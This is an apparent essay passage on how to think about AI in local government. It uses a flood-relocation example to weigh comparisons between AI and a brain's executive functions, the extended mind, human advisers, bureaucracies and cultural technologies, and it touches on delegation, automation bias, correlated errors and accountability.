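|---|---|---|
| Holding goals in mind | List the council's commitments and flag proposals that affect them | Dropping a commitment that no longer matters |
| Inhibiting a response | Hold back any payment that breaks a published rule | Ending a lawful scheme because it does too much harm |
| Switching | Send a crew to a blocked drain when the river rises | Giving up one aim for another |
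| Planning | Arrange 200 moves around school terms and available homes | Choosing who moves first |

In a common test of inhibition, people see the word "red" printed in blue and must name the ink colour. The experimenter sets the goal, and the test measures how well people stick to it. Software can plausibly do this kind of work for a council. In ordinary life, though, people also use these abilities to decide which goal matters most at the moment and when to abandon it. The common proposal reserves those decisions for people.

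Even a timetable can include such a decision, though the council might believe it has delegated only the scheduling. The housing office can move 40 households a year, so moving all 200 will take five years. A program told to minimise costs might leave the 40 most exposed households until the fifth year because they need the most expensive homes. If the chance of a severe flood is 2% a year, the four extra years expose these households to a further risk of about 8%.

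The decision to stop a scheme is sometimes easier to delegate than the common proposal suggests. Robodebt's averaged debts almost always differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, so a system told to block debt letters if more than 5% differed would have stopped the scheme at the start. The council might want a person to decide whether to pause payments to families who have already left their homes, because a needless pause there could do great harm, while a needless pause in sending debt letters does little. A stopping rule also works only if the officials responsible for the scheme can't quietly switch it off.

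Ownership is a deeper problem for the comparison. A person's executive functions belong to the person who lives with the results, so someone who plans a journey badly misses her own train. When a council uses a supplier's system, the supplier chooses the default settings, decides when to update them and may earn more if the council uses the system more. Residents bear most of the harm from bad plans. The council can narrow this gap by running its own copy, controlling the updates and writing its priorities into the contract.

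But even a system that the council owned would not do for the town what a brain's executive functions do for a person. A student who gives up an evening to revise gets the benefit herself, whereas a town that chooses between the wall and retreat may take homes from some people to save the lives of others. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism applies a way of choosing that suits one person to a whole society. The same objection applies to treating a town as a single brain and AI as its planner.

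### Could software become part of an official's mind?

A defender of the comparison could answer that tools can become part of the mind that uses them, as Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while another visitor recalls it from memory. They argued that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for her, and so counts as part of his mind. The main conditions are that he reliably has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and automatically believes what he reads in it.

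If an AI system met these conditions for an official, it would be part of her mind, even if a supplier had built it. But one condition is that she believes its output automatically, which would be automation bias and a neglect of her duty to check. If she does check the output, the system no longer meets that condition. Margondai and colleagues conclude that people who use a language model well consult it rather than extend their minds with it in the classical sense. They also note that Clark himself, writing with Smart and Clowes in 2025, saw similarities between the extended mind and language models that retrieve documents.

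Otto also wrote the notebook himself. Clark and Chalmers suggested, more tentatively, that it might matter whether he had consciously accepted the information in the past. An official has never read most of the text a language model learned from. The conflict is less serious for narrow tools. Hardly anyone rechecks a calculator, and an official could reasonably stop rechecking a program that looks up addresses on a flood map once it had passed enough tests.

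The term "AI extenders", from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold (2019), fits better. It covers systems that extend a person's abilities without requiring automatic belief. Unlike a notebook, an extender can adapt and has considerable abilities of its own, so it brings risks of lost skill, dependence and manipulation. A supplier's update could change which plans the council's software lists first, whereas nobody rewrites Otto's notebook overnight. An extender can also shift power between people. If the mayor has one and opposition councillors do not, she can produce arguments and objections faster than they can answer them.

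### Advisers, bureaucracies and cultural technologies

The comparison with a human adviser better reflects the fact that AI speaks and makes recommendations. Councillors already know to question advisers, ask about conflicts of interest and seek a second opinion. But Duede argues that the grounds for trusting experts don't apply to deep learning. A physicist can accept a theorem on a respected mathematician's word, but only because somebody has the proof and other mathematicians can examine it. Even if a network has reasons for its output, nobody can examine them in this way.

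Duede finished his article just before ChatGPT appeared, and today's chatbots explain their answers at length. If a chatbot supports its advice with an engineering report, the council can read the report. The council's trust then rests on the evidence in the report rather than on the chatbot's expertise.

A single model can also advise far more councils than any person could. If 300 councils each have their own adviser, and each adviser has a 5% chance of overlooking some danger, about 15 councils will miss it and can learn from the others. If all 300 rely on one model that has the same 5% chance of error and gives the same advice everywhere, there is a 5% chance that they all miss the danger; otherwise none do. The average number of mistakes is the same, but when the model is wrong, no neighbouring council has a different answer that might reveal the error.

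A bureaucracy, like a model, handles large numbers of cases by sorting them into categories, and people can exploit what the categories leave out. The historian William Cronon describes how nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into broad grades. Grain elevator owners mixed just enough good grain into poorer grain to reach a higher grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold them the grain. Software that classified flood damage as "minor" or "major" could create similar opportunities for landlords. Safeguards used in bureaucracies, such as written rules, records and appeals, may therefore suit models too.

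It works less well for unusual cases. Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein (2019) point out that an official can rethink a rule when a new kind of case comes up, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with unjustified confidence. A family on a houseboat might prompt an official to ask what the council meant by "home". Language models can discuss such a case more flexibly than older algorithms could, but the council still has to decide whether to change the rule for future cases.

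*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have gathered, often by leaving out detail. For example, a buyer can learn something about supply and demand from a price without knowing about every farm and factory. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application indirectly draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants. This comparison accounts for the borrowed text, which the telescope comparison leaves out. It also implies that models will be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones, so the town should check the houseboat case more carefully than a standard grant letter.

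The comparison also changes what counts as adequate oversight. Farrell and colleagues note that societies developed editors, peer review and libel law to deal with print, and deposit insurance and financial regulators to deal with markets. These institutions took sustained effort to build and needed constant revision. By that standard, asking each official to check her own AI output would be only a small part of adequate oversight. The comparison is weaker for agents built on large models. They can plan, use other software and carry out a task, which no library catalogue or market price can do, although Farrell and colleagues argue that treating the models as intelligent agents is a basic mistake.

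*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It describes an "analogy trap" in which regulators treat AI as a product, as infrastructure or as a platform, and each comparison brings its own incomplete set of rules. It proposes treating some advanced systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. The claim concerns the power such systems have in practice, not whether they are persons. It draws attention to effects that a telescope does not have, such as controlling what information people see and deciding who gets a loan. But a system that owns nothing and holds no office cannot compensate a family or resign. A council that called its relocation software an "actor" could make it easier for the supplier and its own officials to avoid blame.
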